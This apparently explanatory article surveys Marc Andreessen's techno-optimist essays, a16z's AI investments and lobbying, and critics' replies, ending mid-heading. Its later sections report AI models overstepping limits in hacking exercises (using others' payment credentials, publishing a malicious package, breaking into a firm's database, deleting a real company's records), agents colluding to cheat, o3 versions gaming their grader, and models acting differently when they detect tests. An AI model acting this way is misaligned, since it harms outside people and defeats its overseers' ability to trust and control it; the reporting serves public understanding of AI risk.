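# Marc Andreessen on AI: techno-optimism and the campaign against AI safety regulation

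## Who Marc Andreessen is and what he was answering

Marc Andreessen (born 1971) is an American software engineer and investor who co-wrote the browser that brought the World Wide Web to a mass public. With Ben Horowitz, he runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests large investors' money in young technology companies. Since 2023 he has been among the best-known opponents of the view that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, and of laws based on it. He calls his own position techno-optimism, the belief that technology and free markets are the source of nearly all human progress and that people should speed both up. He set out this position in two essays in 2023, and his firm has since promoted it in lobbying and elections.

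### From Mosaic to venture capital

Andreessen grew up in Wisconsin and studied computer science at the University of Illinois, where in 1993 he co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers. Mosaic became the foundation of Netscape, which he co-founded in 1994 and which came to symbolize the first internet boom. He and Horowitz opened their venture firm in 2009. In *Andreessen Horowitz’s shiny, new $15 billion reveals where the firm sees the biggest opportunities*, Garfinkle (2026) describes how the firm went from an upstart to the most talked-about and controversial brand in venture capital.

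Andreessen's reputation as a writer rests on two essays that predate the AI debate. In August 2011, investors were asking whether the prices of young internet companies had become a dangerous bubble. In *Why Software Is Eating the World*, Andreessen (2011) answered, correctly, that they had not. He argued that software companies were about to take over large parts of the economy. He disclosed in the essay that his firm had invested in Facebook, Twitter, Skype and several others.

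The second came out of the pandemic. In April 2020 New York City ran so short of medical gowns that it asked the public for rain ponchos. In *It's Time to Build*, Andreessen (2020) took this as a sign that Western countries could no longer produce enough masks, housing, universities or nuclear reactors. He ruled out money, capitalism and technical skill as causes, and blamed a lack of will to build as well as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. He challenged both political sides, telling the American right to stop protecting incumbents and daring the left to prove that the public sector could build better hospitals and schools.

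### What he and his firm have at stake

Venture capitalists profit when the companies they own grow in value, so AI policy directly affects a16z's income. Cooley, the law firm that advised on the fundraising, lists the totals in *a16z Raises $1.1 Billion For The Machine Age Fund* (2026): $7.2 billion in April 2024, more than $15 billion in January 2026, $2.2 billion for cryptocurrency in May and $1.1 billion in August. The January total included $6.75 billion for the firm's fifth growth fund, which backs larger startups, and $1.7 billion each for infrastructure and apps, according to Garfinkle. At the end of August, George and Raghuram announced in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* (2026) that further capital had brought the growth fund to $8.5 billion. In the first eight months of 2026, the firm raised about $20 billion.

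Much of this is a bet on AI. The August fund invests in AI hardware, such as chips, memory and networking equipment. In a16z's *The Machine Age Fund*, the partners called building that hardware "our social and national imperative". According to SiliconANGLE's *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* (2026), the firm had already backed more than half a dozen AI infrastructure startups over the previous two years.

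Its best-known AI holding is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Hill, in a passage reproduced in The UnPopulist's *Trump Toady Pete Hegseth Is Quietly Continuing to Refashion the ’Department of War’*, lists it alongside SpaceX, which now develops AI as well as rockets, and the defence companies Anduril, Skydio and Hadrian. All five have Pentagon contracts. In December 2023 a16z also led a funding round for Mistral, a French company that publishes open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. (Andreessen calls such models open source.) The firm also makes small consumer investments. The 18 investments that Johnston (2026) surveys in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, written for the watchdog group The Midas Project, include AI companion apps and a $1 million stake in Doublespeed, which uses fake social media accounts to present AI-generated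 advertising as posts by real people. Johnston chose the 18 for their notoriety, so they are not a representative sample of the portfolio.

Different laws would affect different companies in this portfolio. Safety duties for developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, would apply to OpenAI. Limits on publishing model weights would affect Mistral, and rules for chatbots that befriend children would affect the companion apps. The portfolio also includes both large established companies and startups, a distinction a16z itself makes when it calls startups "Little Tech".

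Andreessen has been a director of Meta, a large company that owns Facebook and develops AI models, since 2008. Shareholders re-elected him on 27 May 2026 with about 96% of the votes cast, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). His term runs until the next annual meeting.

He also sits on two US government advisory bodies, neither of which makes rules, and was appointed to both in 2026. On 25 March the White House named him to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as Zeitzer (2026) reported in *Washington Update*. Almost all of the council's first 13 members were current or former chief executives of big technology companies, and university scientists were nearly absent, according to Taylor (2026) in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. On 29 June the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, put him on its Defense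 Policy Board. The board gives the department's leaders independent strategic advice, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026).

Andreessen had campaigned for Donald Trump, the president who made room for him. He and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, citing complaints about the Biden administration's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and antitrust. Masnick and Bode, in Techdirt's *marc andreessen* archive, give a hostile account of that decision and emphasize another of Andreessen and Horowitz's complaints, that President Biden and some of his agency heads would not meet them.

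### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had 100 million users within about two months, by one widely repeated estimate, and people who had never thought about AI were talking to it. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023.

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about AI for two decades, wrote in Time that six months was far too little. He expected that building superhuman AI under present conditions would kill everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with states ready to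 enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre.

On 30 May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Earlier that month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI and suggested licences for the most powerful models.

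Yudkowsky wanted the work to stop, Altman wanted to carry on under licence, and the one-sentence statement proposed no policy. All three expressed concern about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

That concern arises because engineers train a modern AI system on data, reward the outputs they like and test the result, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. The system may therefore learn a goal that resembles the intended one during training but departs from it elsewhere. Alignment is the problem of making the system pursue what its developers and users intend. A badly aligned system of modest ability is a nuisance, but one far more capable than people might resist correction, because being switched off would keep it from its goal, whatever the goal was. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form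 in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), and his stock illustration, a machine that converts the world into paperclips, has come up in the debate ever since.

Andreessen's reply, "Why AI Will Save the World", appeared on 6 June, one week after the extinction statement. It ran to nearly 7,000 words, as Guzman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*. Later that month he discussed it with Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, in *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*. Thompson, who said he mostly agreed with Andreessen, asked who the essay was for and whether a cynic might read it as an investor's pitch. Andreessen answered that the industry had a duty to explain what it was building. Earlier in the interview, he had said that, as a regulated investment adviser, he tries not to mention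 particular companies in public.

Besides the general duty to explain, Andreessen had a more specific, political reason to respond. He said that a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", as well as in Brussels and other capitals, and that he could no longer let the calls for laws go unanswered. He compared his frustration to what he had felt over the rain ponchos in 2020. He said he had learned from the pandemic that officials and experts in a panic stop correcting their mistakes, and he saw the same psychology in the response to AI.

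Andreessen was also troubled that some of the people predicting disaster had invented the technology, because the public naturally assumed they could foresee its effects. He thought this was a mistake and pointed to the nuclear physicists who campaigned against nuclear power. In his view, they were excellent at physics but terrible at predicting what it would do to society. Thompson asked why, by the same reasoning, anyone should listen to the founder of Netscape. Andreessen replied that he was one voice among many and was not the one forecasting doom. This only partly answers the question, since he was forecasting benefits on a scale he compared to the discovery of fire.

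Andreessen's picture of Washington needs some qualification, because he was trying to head off laws that did not yet exist. In June 2023 Washington had hearings and proposals but no significant AI statute, and the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, as Shin (2023) pointed out in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

### Doomers and accelerationists

In the interview Andreessen calls his opponents "doomers", a dismissive word for people who think AI may cause a catastrophe. He mostly uses it there for readers of Bostrom. He traces their ideas to the "singularity", the science-fiction idea of a moment when computers surpass all human minds and the future becomes unpredictable. Early enthusiasts expected paradise to follow. Andreessen says the doomers kept the idea of a sweeping transformation but expect it to end in catastrophe.

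Elsewhere he defines his opponents much more broadly. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the second of the year's essays, treats "existential risk" as one of many names for a single campaign of demoralisation, along with "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". He also uses "doomer" loosely, for people who worry about jobs, inequality or harmful content. These groups overlap less than this suggests. Many people who fear for their wages think the extinction scenario is absurd, and an argument that answers one fear may not answer the other. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, shared much of the optimism but complained that Andreessen had lumped together everyone between himself and the extremists on the other side.

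Meyer also called the manifesto "effective-accelerationist". Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and whose members want technology, especially AI, developed as fast as possible. Its name is a mocking reference to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Effective altruist donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk. Anonymous Twitter accounts spread the idea of e/acc, mainly @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. Forbes later identified the person behind @BasedBeffJezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

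Both accounts appear in the manifesto's closing list of 56 "patron saints", whom Andreessen recommends in place of footnotes. The list also includes Adam Smith, Andy Warhol and the fictional John Galt. The manifesto's text is better evidence of the link to e/acc than the list. Andreessen writes "We believe in accelerationism" and defines it as the deliberate propulsion of technological development. He also borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, the British philosopher from whom e/acc took much of its vocabulary.

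Andreessen disagrees with e/acc about the future of machines. In their July 2022 notes on the movement's principles, the two anonymous writers professed no special loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence, which leaves room for machines to succeed humanity. Andreessen insists that machines work for people and always will. He is e/acc's ally and most powerful patron, but he does not necessarily share its stranger doctrines.

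### Chronology, June 2023 to November 2026

- 6 June 2023: Andreessen publishes "Why AI Will Save the World".
- 29 June 2023: Stratechery publishes his interview with Ben Thompson.
- 16 October 2023: He publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto".
- 5 July 2024: Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, call bad government policy the chief threat to startups.
- July 2024: The two men endorse Trump for president.
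- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, an AI safety bill that a16z had opposed.
- August 2025: a16z helps to launch a $100 million super PAC, a committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates.
- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws, for which a16z had pressed, according to Johnston.
- 1 January 2026: a16z reissues a 2023 podcast, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.
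- 25 March 2026: Andreessen joins the president's science and technology council.
- 29 June 2026: He joins the Defense Policy Board.
- 28 August 2026: a16z announces its $1.1 billion fund for AI hardware.
- 3 November 2026: Americans vote in the midterm elections that the super PAC set out to influence.

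## Andreessen's case for building AI as fast as possible

*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) starts from the claim that the best-validated finding of social science is that more intelligent people do better at almost everything, including school, work, health, creativity and settling conflicts. Andreessen also credits human intelligence with producing science, medicine and industry, without which he says people would still live in mud huts. He argues that AI adds to that intelligence, and expects it to provide a tutor for every child and an assistant for every scientist, artist and head of government. He predicts that this would bring faster growth, new medicines and fewer deaths in war, since commanders with better advice would make fewer terrible mistakes. He calls developing and spreading AI "a moral obligation".

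The argument is less rigorous than he makes it sound. The research he relies on compares people with one another, and part of what a clever person gains, such as a better job, is an advantage over rivals that would vanish if everyone had the same assistant. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who wrote hostile notes on the essay, objects that intelligence also produced the world's weapons and that Andreessen lists only the successes. Andreessen also says that living standards have risen about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. Deirdre McCloskey, an economic historian on his list of patron saints, puts the rise in rich countries since 1800 at about thirtyfold. Even so, a thirtyfold rise is enormous, and a tool that sped up medical research would help nearly everyone.

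### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen calls the widespread fear of AI a moral panic, like those that greeted electric light, cars and the internet, though he concedes that a panic can grow around a legitimate concern. To explain how panic becomes law, he borrows the "Baptists and bootleggers" account of regulation from economics. The American economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase in 1983, thinking of Sunday bans on alcohol sales. Andreessen's example is national Prohibition in the 1920s.

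The Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was destroying society and demanded a ban. The bootleggers sold alcohol illegally and grew rich once the ban had removed their lawful competitors. Politicians could justify the law with the Baptists' moral reasons. In the AI debate, Andreessen casts people who believe in existential risk as the Baptists. His bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation kept out startups and open-source rivals. If a licence to train a large model required $10 million of audits and paperwork, a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice the cost, but a ten-person startup would have to close.

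Andreessen's modern example is banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up banks so large that the government could not let them fail, and Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. Andreessen argues that the big banks co-opted the law, and they are now much larger. Their growth fits his theory but doesn't prove it. Some of it came before the law, when JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in 2008, and large banks fought many of the law's provisions. But the cost of complying with complicated rules does fall more heavily on small banks, as his theory requires.

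The theory is about who profits from a law and doesn't establish whether the danger the law is meant to prevent is real. Andreessen accepts this. He writes that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right", and then discusses the fears themselves.

### Killer machines, censorship and crime

Andreessen discusses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four and accepts the fifth.

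Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to do so, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He thinks it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster and, since it is not alive, it has no goals and cannot want anyone dead. His critics reply that a machine can pursue a goal without being alive. Andreessen also considers the fear unscientific, because the people who hold it propose no test that could prove them wrong. He attributes their conviction to self-importance, to jobs that pay them to raise the alarm, and to a culture he compares to apocalyptic cults.

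When Andreessen discusses harmful content, he uses "alignment" in an unusual sense, to mean control over what AI may say. He grants that every country bans some content, such as child pornography. But he says social media has shown that once a company has a system for removing the worst material, officials and activists press it to remove more. He calls this slippery slope "an inevitability". He thinks the stakes are higher with AI because he expects it to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so a small group that set its limits would have power over far more than social media posts. He is right that such pressure exists, but "inevitability" is too strong. Democracies have banned child pornography for decades without moving on to general censorship.

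Andreessen agrees that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI. He does not think a ban could stop them, because anyone can copy code, and enforcement would take a world government that monitored every computer. Hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, so he would enforce existing laws and give defenders AI of their own. To counter faked videos, for instance, he suggests cryptographic signatures that let viewers check where a recording came from. Critics doubt that prosecuting people after a biological attack would do much to remedy the harm.

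Andreessen ranks Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest danger. He writes that China's Communist Party sees AI as a way to control the population and intends to spread that model abroad through telecoms networks, loans and consumer apps. He takes his strategy, "We win, they lose," from Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union.

From all this he draws a plan in five parts:

- Big AI companies may build as fast as they can, but governments must not shield them from competition.
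- Startups get the same freedom, with neither protection nor government assistance.
- Open-source AI faces no regulatory barriers at all.
- Governments and companies together use AI to defend society against misuse, and also against malnutrition, disease and climate change.
- Companies, scientists and governments together secure Western dominance in AI, "ultimately including inside China itself".

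Andreessen's plan gives government a large role as a partner in defence and in the contest with China, but he objects to government regulation of AI.

### Growth, markets and "a form of murder"

Four months later, Andreessen widened the argument in his manifesto from AI to economic growth in general. He names three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can keep raising output indefinitely, because populations are shrinking across the developed world and resource use has physical and political limits.

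Andreessen relies on free markets to determine which technologies are built. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner can gather what millions of buyers and sellers know about their own needs and costs. Prices combine that knowledge. A high price attracts entrepreneurs, and their competition drives it down. Andreessen therefore calls the market "a discovery machine".

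He then argues that most of the value of a new technology goes to society, citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market economy is "inherently philanthropic". Nordhaus's estimate is an average for American business from 1948 to 2001. A company that shut out rivals for a long time could keep much more, so the gains from AI may not be shared in the same proportion.

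In the June essay, Andreessen had reached a similar conclusion about inequality by arguing that the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to as many people as possible. Elon Musk sold expensive Teslas first and used the money to develop cheaper ones, and in 2023 Microsoft and Google were already giving away chatbots. Andreessen blames inequality on housing, education and health care, where he says government intervention keeps new technology out.

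This is a good argument that nearly everyone will be able to use AI. It is a much weaker argument that the wealth from AI will be widely shared. People who can use a chatbot for free can still lose their salaries, and 2% of a vast sum is a fortune if only a few people share it. Musk became the richest man in the world by exactly the route that Andreessen describes.

Andreessen's faith in technology leads to the manifesto's best-known claim, that slowing AI down would let people die. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and he describes deaths that happen because AI was held back as "a form of murder".

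Most people distinguish between killing someone and failing to develop a cure in time, but a delay could also save lives. Suppose that AI would save 100,000 lives a year, and that a one-year delay to take more care would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by one in ten thousand. The delay would then lose 100,000 lives and save 800,000 on average. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows that the murder charge holds only if the risk of extinction is practically zero, as Andreessen had argued it was in June.

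He also lists his enemies. Besides "existential risk" and "trust and safety", they include stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, cartels and the "ivory tower" of experts. He is especially hostile to the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe. He says its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power, and he thinks stopping nuclear power was perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

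Andreessen writes that these enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He invites people who hold those ideas to change sides, though he also describes them as suffering from resentment, bitterness and rage. He had been harsher in June, when he called the bootleggers "manipulative and venal".

### Will AI take the jobs?

Andreessen's argument about jobs is the most carefully reasoned part of his case. He says people who fear mass unemployment commit the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work. If it did, every task a machine took over would leave less work for people.

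A small example shows why it is false. A town buys 1,000 chairs a year. Each takes ten hours to make at $20 an hour, so it sells for $200 if we ignore materials and profit. A new machine halves the labour, and competition brings the price down to $100. The chairmakers lose 5,000 hours of work, but the town's households save $100,000. They spend it on restaurant meals, which pays for 5,000 hours of cooking and serving at the same wage. The town has as much work and as many chairs as before, plus the meals. A worker can now buy a chair with five hours' pay instead of ten. Andreessen adds that employers bid up the wages of workers who produce more, and that the cycle never ends because people always want more.

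He can point out that by late 2019, after public alarms over outsourcing and then automation, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. But some earlier periods were painful. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British wages stagnated for the first four decades of the nineteenth century while output per worker rose quickly. Jacobs also asks whether the new jobs will be as satisfying as the old ones.

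Economists who worry about AI have a reply that does not depend on the fallacy. They agree that people will always want more things, but doubt that humans will be the cheapest way to supply them. Suppose an automated kitchen in the town can do an hour of a cook's work for $5. The households still spend their $100,000, and it buys four times as many meals. But the money goes to the kitchen's owner, and wages collapse because a human cook can compete only by accepting $5 an hour or less. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies advanced AI, told The New York Times in February 2026 that if companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a person, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy" (Fortune, 2026).

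In the manifesto, Andreessen claimed that comparative advantage guarantees high employment whatever machines can do. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still hires the secretary, because each hour she spends typing is an hour without surgery. But this depends on the surgeon's hours being scarce. If she could copy herself for $5 an hour, a copy would do the typing. Comparative advantage therefore protects people's jobs only while computing power for AI is scarce or expensive. Andreessen does expect a shortage, which was a topic of an April 2026 interview, a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). But his firm's AI hardware fund invests in companies that could help end it.

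In the June essay, Andreessen also considers the extreme case in which machines replace all existing human labour. He predicts that productivity would grow faster than ever and prices would fall to "virtually zero". Demand would surge, and entrepreneurs would create new industries and hire as many people and AIs as they could. If AI took those jobs too, the cycle would repeat. "We should be so lucky," he writes. He was still making a similar argument in October 2025, according to Burleigh in Fortune, calling the idea of AI making everyone poor a "fallacy" and saying prices would drop even if it did happen.

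This does not fully answer the objection. Andreessen assumes the new industries would hire people, which is the point in dispute. Low prices help only people who have some income, and cheap robots would not make land cheap. Without wages, most people would need to own a share of the machines or receive money from the state. Andreessen accepts a welfare system for the vulnerable but rejects a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals".

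### Human-level AI and the layoffs of 2026

In 2026 Andreessen repeated the argument about jobs while making much larger claims for the technology. On 19 May he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI had reached human level, saying "We crossed that about 3 months ago" (Hale, 2026), which would be around February. By this account Korinek's condition has already been met, so Andreessen can no longer answer the economists by saying that AI will fall short of human ability.

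Andreessen says that AI makes people more capable. His firm's summary of his conversation with Rogan, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), describes AI as a layer of "cognitive augmentation" that gives one person the abilities of a team of experts. He made the same case a month later to the writer Michael Malice. According to Lenny's Newsletter, he also said on Lenny's Podcast that AI is arriving just in time to make up for shrinking populations and weak productivity.

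He gave Rogan examples of AI making workers more valuable and of AI doing their jobs instead. Common Dreams, a progressive news site critical of him, quotes the interview at length. Andreessen imagined a programmer in charge of thousands of bots, and said that coders who use AI now work longer hours than ever because they get so much done. He also described a graphic designer who grows angry when a client keeps changing the brief, and praised the bot that would redo the work cheerfully and "never files HR complaints". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, responded that Washington should tax AI agents more heavily than workers.

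Much of the dispute is about speed. In April the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sorted the participants into the "alarmed", the "patient" and the "excited", and Fortune places Andreessen firmly among the excited. The camps disagree about how fast AI will improve, how quickly firms can adopt it, and whether new jobs will appear in time for the people who lose old ones. In the April interview, though, Andreessen sounded closer to the patient camp. He said that change will come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect, because a world of eight billion people is messy. Slow adoption would give workers time to adjust, but it would also delay the boom he promised in 2023.

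He dismisses the job losses that companies have already announced. In March he said that companies were 75% overstaffed and that AI was the "silver bullet excuse" for cutting staff (Angelo, 2026, *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*). In April he declared that stories of AI job loss were "all fake" and predicted a "massive jobs boom". The day after he spoke to Rogan, Meta, where he is a director, cut 8,000 jobs and moved thousands of other workers into AI roles. The same day, the software company Intuit announced that it would cut about 17% of its staff to concentrate on AI. Such announcements can't settle whether AI is causing job losses, because a company that hired too many people has a reason to blame AI, as Andreessen says, and a company that uses AI and stops hiring has no layoffs to announce.

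## Whether AI itself can be dangerous: the critics' answers and the evidence

The argument about jobs assumes that AI will do what its owners want. Some of Andreessen's critics doubt that and think a capable enough system could kill everyone. Others share most of his optimism but would build protective technology first. A third group cares more about his politics and logic than about AI.

### Who answered him

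Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, replied to the June 2023 essay in "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI". He agreed that AI could bring enormous benefits, but complained that Andreessen had dismissed the danger without answering the arguments that it is real. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, suggested a reason in "The Dial of Progress". He thought Andreessen saw a single dial running from stagnation to progress, and believed that admitting any danger from AI would help the people who block houses and nuclear power stations. Mowshowitz himself supports building both, but still fears that AI could cause human extinction.

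Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote *My techno-optimism* in November 2023. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agrees that delaying technology usually does great harm, but he makes an exception for AI. Most disasters leave survivors who can rebuild, and he thinks a hostile superintelligence might not. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admired the essay for combining ideas that people usually treat as opposed.

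Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, also wants more building, but in October 2023 he called Andreessen's outlook "reactionary futurism", by which he meant a desire for new technology combined with nostalgia for an older, harsher society and contempt for anyone who would restrain its strong men. Alan Jacobs went through the June essay line by line and objected to its leaps of logic. Neither critic's objections show that AI is dangerous.

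### Can a machine that isn't alive have a goal?

Andreessen bases his case against extinction risk on the claim that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive". *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a response from another venture capital firm, Point Nine, argued that this short sentence contains a remarkable number of questionable assumptions.

The assumption that only living things have goals is doubtful. A chess program is not alive and has no feelings about its queen, but it will defend the queen because losing it makes winning less likely. When critics say an AI has a goal, they mean only that it picks whichever actions lead towards some result. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the extinction argument for MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded. They think AI far smarter than people is very likely to have goals in this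 sense, and very likely to pursue the wrong ones. Companies have a strong reason to build AI that pursues goals, since an assistant that gives up when its plan fails can't finish a long project.

Andreessen is right that training need not give a machine an animal's fear of death. The rest of the argument was largely about definitions in 2023, but there is now evidence from real systems.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during hacking exercises. Each model was told to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

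The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to pay for one with other people's payment credentials and then looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider, opened an account on PyPI, the public library programmers use to install most Python software, and uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

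Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers doubted that this explained its behaviour. When they reran the episode from various points with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, while acknowledging that it might do harm. It stopped only when the evidence was conclusive. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company, assumed that the exercise covered the company, and deleted some of the company's records. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

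Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned, but found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything. Andreessen could fairly say that people had ordered a cyberattack, switched off the safeguards and left access open. The incidents are still hard to reconcile with his 2023 description of AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology", because Anthropic owned these models and did not want them to do this.

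The problem is not confined to one mistake. In a separate British government test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026). This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) described patterns across the industry, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents took part, according to *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that agents at OpenAI had also worked together to cheat on tasks and gain internet access. In Anthropic's four incidents, by contrast,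 each model acted alone.

One wrong goal that a model can learn in training is to score well with the automated grader, regardless of what its developers want. This usually looks the same as obeying the developers, because the grader usually rewards the right thing. To separate the two goals, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and taught the other the reverse. Then they gave both copies a task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise.

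| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when taught that the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version followed the grader far more closely, and sometimes wrote that it was doing so. The trend also appeared on some coding tasks. OpenAI did not release these versions, and safety training might have changed the result. But nobody had programmed in a tendency to please the grader, and further training strengthened it.

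None of this means that present models are likely to cause a catastrophe. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as their best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But they called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report.

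This supports Andreessen's position on the AI of 2026, but only on the grounds that the AI is too weak to be dangerous. He can't easily use that argument, because such AI gets less safe as it improves, and he says that AI has reached human level.

### What would count as a test?

Andreessen's complaint that the fear is unscientific is stronger than his point about life. He also asked, "How do we know when we are getting into a danger zone?"

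Later evidence supports some of their predictions. They expected systems trained on rewards to pursue the reward itself, and capable systems to treat limits as obstacles. The o3 experiments and the intrusions bear out both predictions. They also expected models to behave differently when observed. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, and Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognized a test and chose the answer they expected to please the examiner.

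Another prediction has done badly so far, and Andreessen can fairly count it against the doomers. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a single project's AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Several companies have kept pace with one another, and progress has taken years of spending on enormous data centres.

Companies now set thresholds in advance, which also partly answers his question about the danger zone. One of Anthropic's thresholds is for AI that automates AI research, which could make later progress much faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A security blogger noted in *Anthropic's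 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had also raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low".

These are judgments, and the methods behind them are immature. Cotra (2026), who worries about losing control of AI, concedes much of Andreessen's point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She says that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims that outsiders could verify or falsify.

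Nobody can safely test the central prediction, that an AI able to seize control would do so, because that would require building one and giving it the chance. Researchers study weaker models instead. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), this may mislead them because a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and because models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

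The British test shows how difficult the second problem is. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 on similar exercises. Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether training had improved the newer models or they had detected that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Andreessen's position has the same weakness, because he does not say in either essay what a machine would have to do to persuade him that it was dangerous.

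### The "black box" claim

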